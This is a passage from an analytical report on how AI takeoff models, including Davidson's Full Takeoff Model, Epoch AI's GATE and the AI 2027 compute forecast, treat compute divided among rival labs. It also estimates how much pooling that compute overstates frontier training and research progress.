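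The duplicated share is a fraction of the rival's own compute, which may be much smaller than the leader's. If 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute went to reproducing abilities GPT-5 already had, that was 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-5 (own calculation).

No comparable measurement exists for experiments, which take most of a lab's R&D compute. Labs probably repeat many of the same basic tests, but differences in efficiency between companies suggest that they also learn different things. The redundant share could be well below 70%, or above it if most experiments only rediscover what rivals already know.

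## Where takeoff models pool compute

Rivalry between labs can affect a takeoff model through the size of the largest training run and through the research that makes algorithms more efficient. A model that calculates either from the world's total compute needs an assumption about how that compute is divided among developers. The main models make quite different assumptions, and one handles this division fairly carefully for training but pools research completely.

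Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework (2020), or Bio Anchors, forecasts when someone will be able to afford a training run large enough for human-level AI. It doesn't pool compute across labs, so the number of chips that rivals own doesn't affect the result. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, Cotra assumes that spending on a single run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows at 3% a year. Chips also get cheaper and algorithms more efficient on fixed trends. Because the trends are fixed, the framework can't show how spending or algorithms would respond as AI became more useful, which is the main thing a takeoff model has to show.

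### Training in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson extended Cotra's framework into the Full Takeoff Model, an economic model in which AI speeds up its own development. The effective compute of the largest run is still software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run, but the last factor now has two parts:

dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on compute × fraction of world compute in that run

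Both parts rise faster after "wake-up", when governments and companies grasp how much money advanced AI could make. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. World spending on compute then doubles about every three years. That is a guess based on the time it takes to build a chip factory, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, and the recent growth of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. The fraction rises more quickly, but only until it reaches about 10%. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's compute grows and algorithms improve.

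In the model, at most a tenth of the world's compute goes into the largest training run, and the rest is available for running AI systems and for other work.

Davidson is inconsistent about how fast the fraction rises. The summary says it grows about threefold a year, but also gives a growth rate of 72%. These rates are continuously compounded, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or about two, and a threefold increase would be 110% (own calculation). The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives both 75% and 110%. Davidson's simplest estimate, in which the largest run at first gains about 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year, seems to use the lower rate. The growth rates of the fraction, world spending, hardware and software add up to 0.66 OOMs a year with the lower rate and 0.81 with the higher one (own calculation).

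The largest run has to cover four OOMs, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. With 2020 algorithms, the gap runs from 10^32 FLOP, enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, to 10^36, enough for all of them. The evidence for the gap's size is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two OOMs. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

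The number of labs doesn't affect the size of this gap, because the gap is a ratio between two single training runs. World compute affects only how fast the gap is crossed. In Davidson's simplest estimate, raising the fraction of world compute used in the largest training run covers one of the four OOMs. The other three take about eight years at 0.4 OOMs a year, not counting any help from AI. If the gap were only two OOMs, the rising fraction would cover half of it, and the whole crossing would take two or three years.

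### The 10% cap

The cap on the fraction is the Full Takeoff Model's closest equivalent to an assumption about rivalry, although Davidson does not base it on rivalry. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls 10% a realistic maximum and gives the example of a run that uses 30% of the world's compute for four months. Davidson finds this somewhat aggressive, but goes so high because developers would have an economic incentive to combine compute into big runs and because online learning would become important. In online learning, a model keeps training while people use it, so chips that serve customers could presumably also count towards the run.

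Davidson expects engineering to limit how quickly the fraction rises. Developers would have to learn to spread a run efficiently over many more chips, and manufacturers would have to switch production to AI chips. Davidson does not count competition between buyers as a limit. In the fastest scenario, one large company makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and uses it to train a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. That would work only if rivals could not outbid the company or make a similar deal.

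The present fraction is far below the cap. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP was about 0.4% of what the world's running AI chips could have done in 2025 at 40% utilisation. A run at the cap would have been 26 times as large, a gap of 1.4 OOMs. If Grok 4's run is still the largest, the fraction fell to about 0.15% in 2026 because the world's chip stock kept growing, and the gap widened to 1.8 OOMs (own calculation). Davidson counts world compute as if every chip ran at full speed, which would make the fractions smaller still.

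In 2022, Davidson estimated that there were three to four orders of magnitude of room and expected this to shrink to between one and two by 2030. The current figure is already in that range, but the two are not directly comparable because Davidson's 2022 total came from a rough estimate of all the world's discrete GPUs, many of which had nothing to do with AI. That total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The fall in 2026 is harder to fit into the model, in which the fraction rises until 2030, holds steady until wake-up and then rises again. Starting from 0.15%, the fraction would reach the cap in just under four years if it tripled every year, and in about five and a half at Davidson's lower rate (own calculation).

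The cap looks much less modest when compared with what one company has. The fraction can be broken down as follows:

fraction of world compute in the run = developer's share of world compute × share of its chips in the run × fraction of the year

OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. To reach the 10% cap, it would have had to put nine-tenths of its chips into one run for a whole year, leaving almost none for experiments or customers. Davidson's four-month example needs 30% of the world's chips, which was 4.8 million H100e, nearly three times OpenAI's fleet (own calculation). The cap therefore assumes a developer with a much larger share of the world's chips than any existing developer has.

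### Research in the Full Takeoff Model

The model pools research more completely. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account, sets out three production functions, which are formulas for the output produced from inputs such as labour and capital. They cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research (research on algorithms), and all three draw on the same stock of effective compute.

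In Davidson's model, the share of the world's compute that runs AI systems doing software research rises quickly after wake-up to a cap of about 20%. This rise, described in a footnote to Davidson's summary, has a large effect on the later stages of a takeoff. The model treats these AI researchers as one workforce. If five labs each ran a fifth of them and all tried the same idea, the model would still count all of their work as input.

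The extra compute has a limited effect while humans still do much of the research. Davidson gives a range for how far automation raises output, where x is the share of tasks that AI has automated:

smallest increase = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest increase = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

The increase is smallest if AI only matches the people it replaces, who then move to the remaining tasks, and largest with unlimited AI workers. Davidson works this out for GDP and applies the same logic to research. At 50% automation, output rises by a factor of 2 to 8, so even unlimited compute raises it only fourfold above the minimum. At 90%, the range is 10 to 1,000, so compute can make a hundredfold difference (own calculation). Whether the labs share one pool of AI researchers or run five separate ones therefore matters much more near the end of a takeoff than at the start. Software research also needs physical compute for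 experiments, and a shortage of it can hold back progress however many AI researchers there are.

The results of the research are pooled too. The model has a single level of software for the whole world, and it rises with total research:

growth in software efficiency = 1.25 × growth in cumulative research input

In the model, a software improvement immediately makes every chip in the world more productive, including those of labs that had no part in the discovery. In this report's terms, spillover is complete and instant. The model treats hardware improvements the same way, which is more reasonable because most labs buy or rent chips from the same few designers.

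Pooling research does not automatically exaggerate progress. Davidson derived the factor of 1.25 by comparing the growth of research across whole fields with the improvement in their algorithms. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures the research by the number of people who wrote papers in three areas of machine learning, adjusted for salaries. Many of those people must have repeated one another's work. But if half of all research was redundant at both the start and the end of the period, useful research grew as fast as total research, and the fitted factor already accounts for the duplication. The model also has a separate penalty for research done in parallel.

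The fit would become unreliable if the redundant share changed, which it might for two reasons. Labs now publish much less about how they train their models than researchers did in the period Davidson used, so each lab has to rediscover more for itself. And if each lab runs large numbers of similar AI researchers, those researchers may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, as models from different companies already tend to do. Pooling would then overstate the amount of research that helps the most capable models, even though it described the past fairly well.

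World compute also matters in Davidson's model because a developer can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained AI think for longer. In Davidson's example, a run ten times too small for full automation might suffice if the AI gets 100 times as much thinking time. With the best-guess settings, by the time anyone could train a human-level AI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion of them, which leaves plenty for extra thinking. Davidson finds that this tradeoff brings full automation forward by about five years. World compute is the right total for ordinary work, because customers can pay for the extra thinking wherever it happens, but for AI research inside one lab, the relevant total is that lab's own compute.

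Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out who would make these investments and why, and calls its assumptions about spending before and after wake-up "hacky". In a forum discussion of the report, Davidson called the lack of any account of firms' profit incentives "a significant weakness". This is close to admitting that the model omits rivalry, since a firm's reasons for paying for a large run depend on what its competitors are doing.

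### GATE

*GATE* does explain investment, but it does so by removing the competitors. Besides dividing the world's compute between training and inference, its single planner chooses how much to spend on chips, on hardware and software research, and on everything else. There is only one training run, and it never ends:

growth of the largest training run = effective compute allocated to training

All the compute that the planner gives to training goes into this run, so training is fully pooled. The size of the run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Below a certain size, AI can do only the tasks that were already automated at the start. Above it, each tenfold increase automates an equal number of the other tasks until none are left. *GATE* borrows the idea of a FLOP gap from Davidson to describe this range. With a gap of four OOMs, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the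 tasks that weren't automated at the start. More inference can also substitute for a larger run. In one of the paper's examples, allowing 100 times as much inference makes a run of 10^30 FLOP as capable as one of 10^31.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for using a continuous run: developers already train in many overlapping stages, and training budgets grow so quickly that the latest additions make up most of the total. The second reason holds up well for successive models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for 80% of all the training compute ever used, so including earlier years overstates the latest year's compute by a factor of only 1.25. But this reasoning doesn't apply to simultaneous models, because five equal labs use five times as much compute as one lab every year, however fast the total grows (own calculation).

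*GATE* has a single training run because it treats a model's parameters, or weights, as non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. Anyone with the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, so a planner who owns all the world's compute would have little reason to train a second model of the same kind. But real labs can keep others from using their weights, and mostly do. A rival that wants an equally good model of its own has to pay for another run.

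Epoch AI explains that it models a single planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", and it leaves other market structures, including those for effective compute and new software ideas, to later work. This is a reasonable start, because any assumption about how many labs will compete in 2035 would be partly arbitrary. But assuming a single lab is also a choice about market structure, and it is the choice that gives the largest training run.

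Research is pooled in *GATE* as well, but in dollars:

growth in software efficiency = constant × (current efficiency)^−φ × (research spending)^λ

Here φ determines how much harder further improvements become, and λ determines how strongly growth responds to extra spending. The formula uses the world's total spending on software research, and the improvements apply to every chip, as in Davidson's model. Lowering λ gives more cautious results. Epoch AI suggests doing this to represent bottlenecks in human research, but it would also partly account for labs duplicating one another's work.

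An optional add-on to *GATE* accounts for spillover by changing how much the planner invests. When one company's discoveries benefit others, the company does not receive their full value and so has less reason to pay for them. The add-on models this with a short-sighted planner who invests less in research than would be best, but all the compute still belongs to that one planner. The add-on also cannot represent competition leading firms to invest too much, as it did in Loury's model of patent races.

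Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *GATE*, pointed out that it does not discuss how much compute goes to R&D experiments. He also found it unclear how the model accounts for AI systems speeding up research as they become faster and more capable. The omission of experiment compute matters a lot for duplication. Researchers in *GATE* need only money to improve algorithms, so the compute that real labs use for experiments can instead go toward making the model's single training run larger.

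Epoch AI recommends using *GATE* to derive broad patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. That advice also suits the model's pooling of compute under a single planner, which may be good enough for questions such as whether automation would lead to more investment in chips. But the planner's run is closer to an upper limit on the size of the best model in a particular year than to a forecast of it.

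### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The forecast that Dean wrote for the *AI 2027* scenario follows one leading company instead of the world as a whole. World compute still comes first in the calculation, but Dean divides it before working out the size of a training run. For Agent-1, a fictional model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, the steps are (own calculation from Dean's figures):

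18 million H100e worldwide × 9% leader's share × 40% used for training = 650,000 H100e

650,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30% utilisation × 2.1 × 10^7 seconds = 4 × 10^27 FLOP

The table shows the shares for each of the scenario's models. The last column multiplies the two before it (own calculation).

| Model | Training period | Leader's share of world compute | Share of leader's compute used for training | Share of world compute |
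|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

Even in a scenario of very rapid progress, the leader's training never uses more than about 5% of the world's compute, which is half of Davidson's cap. Only Agent-2 trains for about a year, so the other runs use a smaller share of a year's compute.

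This method avoids counting rivals' chips as the leader's, but it needs a forecast of the leader's share. Dean, using OpenAI as an illustration, expects the share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The leader's compute then grows 40-fold in three years, because the world's stock grows about tenfold and the leader's share quadruples. If the share stayed at 5%, the leader would have a quarter as much compute at the end of 2027.

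Most of the increase in OpenAI's share of world compute comes at the expense of companies that are not developing frontier AI. In Dean's figures, the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier work at Google and Meta rises from 21% of world compute to 65%, which alone would triple OpenAI's share. OpenAI's share of the group's compute rises only from 24% to 31%, a further factor of 1.3. At the end of 2027, the five would still have more than three times as much compute as OpenAI (own calculation). In this forecast, the labs take compute share from other users of AI chips but remain rivals. Dean does assume pooling in China, where most of the country's AI compute moves towards a single national effort.

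Dean's forecast of the leader's share of compute has been fairly accurate so far. Dean gave the leader 9% of world compute for the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had about 9% of all AI chips sold by the end of that year and 11% of those running. Dean's overestimate of the largest training run therefore came mainly from predicting how the leading company would use its compute, which has little to do with rivalry. Dean had been more confident about how compute would be divided between companies, calling that part of the forecast "uncertain but informed".

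Dean also limits research to what one company can run. In this forecast, the leading company has a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2027. It uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, or 1.2% and 7% of the world total. Davidson's model allows 20% of world compute for running AI researchers alone, about 17 times Dean's 1.2%. A factor of five comes from counting the whole world's compute instead of one company's, and a factor of 3.3 from the larger share Davidson allows for running AI researchers (own calculation). Dean keeps that share low because the company would already have plenty of AI researchers and would be short of compute for experiments.

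Modeling a single company also has problems. The company with the most chips may not train the largest model, as Grok 4 showed, or the best one. If several labs take turns in the lead, the best available model improves faster than any one lab's models do. A leading lab also learns from its rivals' papers, products and former staff. Davidson's model overstates this sharing by assuming that every lab gets the full benefit of all research. A forecast based only on the leader's own compute would understate it, unless it separately accounted for what the leader learns from others.

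### The models compared

| Model | Pooled | Divided | Assumption that stands in for rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Nothing | Nothing, because it forecasts one run's budget directly | One run costs up to 1% of US GDP, with slow growth after that |
| Full Takeoff Model, training | World spending on compute | The largest run gets a fraction of the total | The fraction stops rising at about 10% |
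| Full Takeoff Model, software research | Up to 20% of world compute for AI researchers, and all their results | Research and other uses, but not labs | A penalty for parallel research; otherwise complete spillover |
| *GATE* | All training compute, all research spending and all results | Training and inference | One planner; an optional reduction in research investment |
| *AI 2027* compute forecast | China's AI compute, increasingly | World compute between companies, then between uses within the leader | The leader's share rises from 5% to 20% |

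Users can partly add rivalry to the Full Takeoff Model by changing the assumptions in Davidson's online version. Lowering the cap on the largest run from 10% to 5% would match the highest share in Dean's forecast. Research is harder to correct, because lowering the 20% cap would reduce the number of AI researchers, but the remaining ones would still share every result, and the model would still have one level of software for all labs. Representing labs that keep discoveries to themselves would require a separate level of software for each lab and a rate at which discoveries leak between labs.

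## Whether one developer could use the combined compute

Rival training runs are a loss only if their compute could have gone into one larger run. In 2025, OpenAI could have done a run that large without merging with another lab. The models released that year up to September that have public compute estimates used about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in total. The chips OpenAI had for R&D at the end of the year could have done that much training in about 40 days at 40% utilisation (own calculation). OpenAI could therefore have trained a far larger model than it did, so something other than rivals' control of the remaining chips limited the size of its runs.

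The technical obstacles matter more if a developer wants to use whole fleets of chips for one training run. The five leading labs' 6.1 million H100e could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 40 times Grok 4's training compute (own calculation).

### Links between distant data centres

To split a training run across sites, a developer gives each site a copy of the model and part of every batch, the group of examples processed before each parameter update. The sites then exchange and combine the parameter changes they each calculated. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle.

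Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the network, and sending the updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model takes another 190 milliseconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than on a single site. Each link needs 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

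Nobody has publicly shown a run on that scale. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where possible, because long links add points of failure and require permits in many places.

SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Five merged labs would have a worse mismatch, because their hardware would include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and several generations of Nvidia chips.

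Looser coordination could help one developer use the combined compute. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method in which separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and send pieces of their changes to a central synchroniser, without waiting for one another. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, and mixed two generations of TPU in other tests.

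The method also reduces the time lost to hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds (own calculation). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of training at that size. A conventional run that could continue without the failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, while a run split into eight groups of chips did so 88% of the time. The models trained this way were about as good as conventionally trained ones. But the largest run in the paper's experiments, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's compute (own calculation).

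### Power at one site

A single campus avoids the long links but needs a great deal of electricity. If the other labs' chips used as much power per H100e as OpenAI's, the five fleets needed about 6.7 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (own calculation). In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the largest campuses to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would take some work.

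According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One campus could already come close to hosting the labs' combined final runs, as opposed to their combined fleets. Five runs the size of Grok 4's add up to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which about 720,000 H100e could complete in 100 days (own calculation). That is about half of the 1.4 million H100e that xAI was planning for Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

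### Run length and batch size

A lab with few chips could try to compensate by training for longer. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and a long run is stuck with those it started with. For a run that has to finish by a fixed date, starting later means better technology but less time to use it. The best length is:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software)

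If chips deliver 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar each year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, the continuously compounded rates add up to 1.5 and the longest useful run is about eight months (own calculation). Epoch AI bases its main estimate of the limit on the same two trends, and assumes runs of two to nine months in its 2030 study. A lab with a fifth of the combined compute therefore can't match a 100-day combined run by training for 500 days. It needs more chips, which is the main technical argument for pooling.

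Additional chips eventually stop helping too, because training is a sequence of updates and each must wait for the one before. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, which makes each update more accurate, but beyond a "critical batch size" the improvement is small. *Power Lines* (2025) found that this size follows a power law in the amount of training data. Epoch AI assumes that it grows with roughly the square root of the data, and extrapolates to a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for its 10-gigawatt example. The best amount of data grows with about the square root of compute, so the number of updates grows with about the fourth root. A run with five times the compute therefore needs only about 1.5 times as many updates (own calculation). Epoch AI's 2030 study finds that the delays from running updates in sequence would not stop a run until its size reached somewhere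 between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

That limit could be tighter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of updates, more than the supply of unique data, may limit the main phase of training. If so, merged labs would gain little from using their extra chips only for larger batches, and would have to train a larger model or make each update faster. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, has a similar limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger batches work best when extra chips keep the time per step roughly constant and the batch stays near or below the critical size. Even so, Epoch AI considers reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation easier to spread across sites than the main phase of training.

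### The supply of data

Merging five labs would combine their chips but probably wouldn't multiply their training text, since they all draw on the same public web. Under the usual rule that data and model size should grow in proportion, a fivefold larger run needs about 2.2 times as much data (own calculation). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times the largest known training dataset. That would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, four times what the five labs' fleets could have done in 100 days. Images and video could roughly triple the supply. Synthetic data might extend it further, though Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating it would take as much compute as training on it.

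### The largest feasible run

Epoch AI's 2030 study gives a range for each limit.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between updates | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, is likely to be feasible. It expects power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

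The ranges for chips and for power across several sites already allow for rivalry. Epoch AI assumes that one lab gets 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. For power, it expects US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, of which the largest company gets 33% and puts 80% of that into one run:

30 gigawatts × 33% × 80% = 8 gigawatts

A developer with all 30 gigawatts could put 24 into the run, three times the 8 gigawatts available to a developer with a third of the total. Pooling the chips that are now divided among developers would raise the limit on a single run by a factor of 2.5 to 10 (own calculation). Assuming that a developer puts 80% of its compute into one run is much bolder than assuming that it holds 33% of the total, because final runs recently took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. A lab could therefore gain more by shifting its own compute to the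 final run than by absorbing its rivals.

### A national project

A government could do both at once. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run such a project could manage. They assumed that the US government would pool private companies' compute and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak (0.4%, or $122 billion a year) or as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, or $244 billion a year).

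Three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to US companies instead gives 27 million H100e and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run when they wrote, and about two years earlier than the existing trend would reach it.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, enough to bring scaling forward by about a year. That is roughly a quarter of the 500-fold increase on a logarithmic scale (own calculation). The rest comes from buying more chips and committing most of them to one run.

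The chip estimate now looks cautious. If the world has 42 million H100e running at the end of 2026 and the five largest American owners still hold 71% of them, those owners will have about 30 million, a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date (own calculation). Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. They seem to count only 40% of the chips' full power, on the grounds that chips reach only 40% of their peak speed. A site that had to supply full power would need about 18 gigawatts (own calculation), which would make a single campus much harder to build.

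Time is also a difficulty, because developers carry out smaller runs to find problems before a very large one, and more chips don't shorten that sequence much. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also point out that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to be able to supply all the chips.

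### Renting from rivals

Compute can also become concentrated without a merger, as when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, or 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. That equals 23% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and 45% of SpaceXAI's (own calculation). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month in rent, according to Constantin.

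Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reported that Google followed in June with a contract to rent roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX from October 2026 to June 2029. The contract is worth about $30 billion in total (own calculation). Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reported that by November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies, while Elon Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

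These deals give the leading labs control of more chips, but they don't necessarily lead to larger training runs. Anthropic said Colossus 1 would improve capacity for Claude subscribers. That capacity is for inference, though adding it may free other chips for research. Anthropic also has an agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts from 2027, so Google, one of its closest competitors, will supply much of its compute growth.

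### Faster growth of the leaders

The leaders can also absorb the world's compute by outgrowing everyone else. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples:

combined share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two labs' share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The result is sensitive to small changes in growth rates. If the two labs' compute grew 3.5-fold a year, their share would take four and a half years to double. If the world total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, their share would double in about 1.6 years and reach 100% in under four (own calculation).

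Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could sustain such a lead for a few years because their revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. In Dean's *AI 2027* forecast, the leader's share also rises steeply. But once the labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require global AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

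Two labs that together had 84% of the world's compute would still be rivals. If they were equal in size, each would have 42%, and treating the total as one developer's compute would overstate what either could use by a factor of two.

### One project or several

The case for a state-led merger rests largely on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab and that the stakes are too high to leave the labs as they are. Other proposals would pool compute between countries, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project.

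Forethought's best guess in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give one organisation too much power. A single project could combine the labs' chips and would have less reason to neglect safety in order to beat domestic rivals. It would have fewer systems to protect from spies but would be a more tempting target, and China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also cancel some of the time gained from pooling compute.

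Weaker competition could also reduce investment. At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, so a merged lab would have had more than OpenAI alone unless the merger cut the total by more than 71%. Slower growth would be a greater danger. If the merged lab's compute tripled every year, while the leading lab's would have quadrupled under competition, the merged lab would lose its advantage in about four and a half years (own calculation). A merger would also mean fewer independent attempts, and so less protection against one lab's mistakes.

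Economies of scale don't necessarily lead to a single developer either. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project does only the main phase of training and safety testing, then shares models close to the frontier with several companies that adapt and sell them. This would remove most of the repetition in the largest runs while leaving some competition. The companies would still repeat one another's post-training experiments, and everyone would depend on the central project's choice of base model.

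## How much pooling overstates frontier compute and the pace of progress

As long as the leading labs keep separate fleets of chips, a forecast that pools them overstates the compute behind the best models. The size of the error depends on how much compute the rivals have and how much of their work also helps the leader. The calculations below start from the estimates of the five largest labs' chips at the end of 2025. Results without a named source are this report's own calculations.

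### The pooling ratio and spillover

The pooling ratio is R = W ÷ L, where W is the pooled compute and L is the leader's. For the five labs, with 6.13 million H100e against OpenAI's 1.74 million, it was 3.5. That would be the whole overstatement if the rivals' work did nothing for OpenAI. But labs learn from one another, so some of the rivals' compute should count. If s is the fraction of it that is useful to the leader, then:

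effective frontier compute = L + s × (W − L)

overstatement = W ÷ effective frontier compute = R ÷ (1 + s × (R − 1))

If s = 0.5, half of the rivals' 4.39 million H100e counts toward effective frontier compute, which is then 3.9 million H100e. Pooling overstates this by a factor of 1.6. Pooling is correct if s = 1, because all of the rivals' compute then counts.

A little spillover from rivals to the leader greatly reduces the overstatement, and further increases matter less. Raising s from 0 to 0.3 cuts the overstatement from 3.5 to 2.0, while raising s from 0.7 to 1 cuts it only from 1.3 to 1.0.

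The right value of s depends on what a forecast uses the compute for. For the size of a training run, s is close to zero, because a rival's chips do none of the leader's training. A rival's paper might help the leader train more efficiently, but takeoff models count that as better software. For research, s is higher. A rival's experiment helps the leader if it finds something new and the leader hears about it:

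s = share of rivals' work that is new × share of the new work that reaches the leader

Going by the comparisons of models, about 70% of a rival's final run may be redundant, which would leave 30% new. If half of that new part reaches the leader, s is 0.15 and the overstatement is 2.6. The figure for experiments could be quite different. Models can also be alike because the leader copied a rival's method, in which case s is high. For research, a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for s seems reasonable and gives an overstatement of 1.6 to 2.8.

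A forecast that pools all 16 million H100e running worldwide counts 9.2 times as much compute as OpenAI used. The four rival labs had only 31% of the compute that OpenAI did not use. Little of the rest would help anyone train a better language model, so applying s to it would be wrong. Even if all of the rivals' work were fully useful to OpenAI, effective frontier compute would be 6.13 million H100e, and the world total would still be 2.6 times as large.

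R is one of the less uncertain numbers here. It stays between 2.8 and 4.0 after allowing for errors in the fleet estimates or for Chinese labs, and it is about 3.4 if only R&D compute is counted. The choice of leader affects R more. OpenAI had the most chips, but if the best models come from Anthropic, making it the leader with 1.19 million H100e, R rises to 5.2.

### From a ratio to months

A fixed overstatement is equivalent to a delay, because the leader's compute will eventually grow to the size of today's pool. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is:

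t = ln R ÷ ln g

When some of the rivals' work is useful, the overstatement replaces R. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, overstating compute by a factor of 3.5 is equivalent to ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.9 years of growth, or about 11 months. The table gives the result for other values of s.

| s | Effective frontier compute (million H100e) | Overstatement | OOMs | Delay at fourfold growth (months) |
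|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3.06 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.94 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.13 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

For the world's 16 million H100e, with s = 0, the delay is 19 months.

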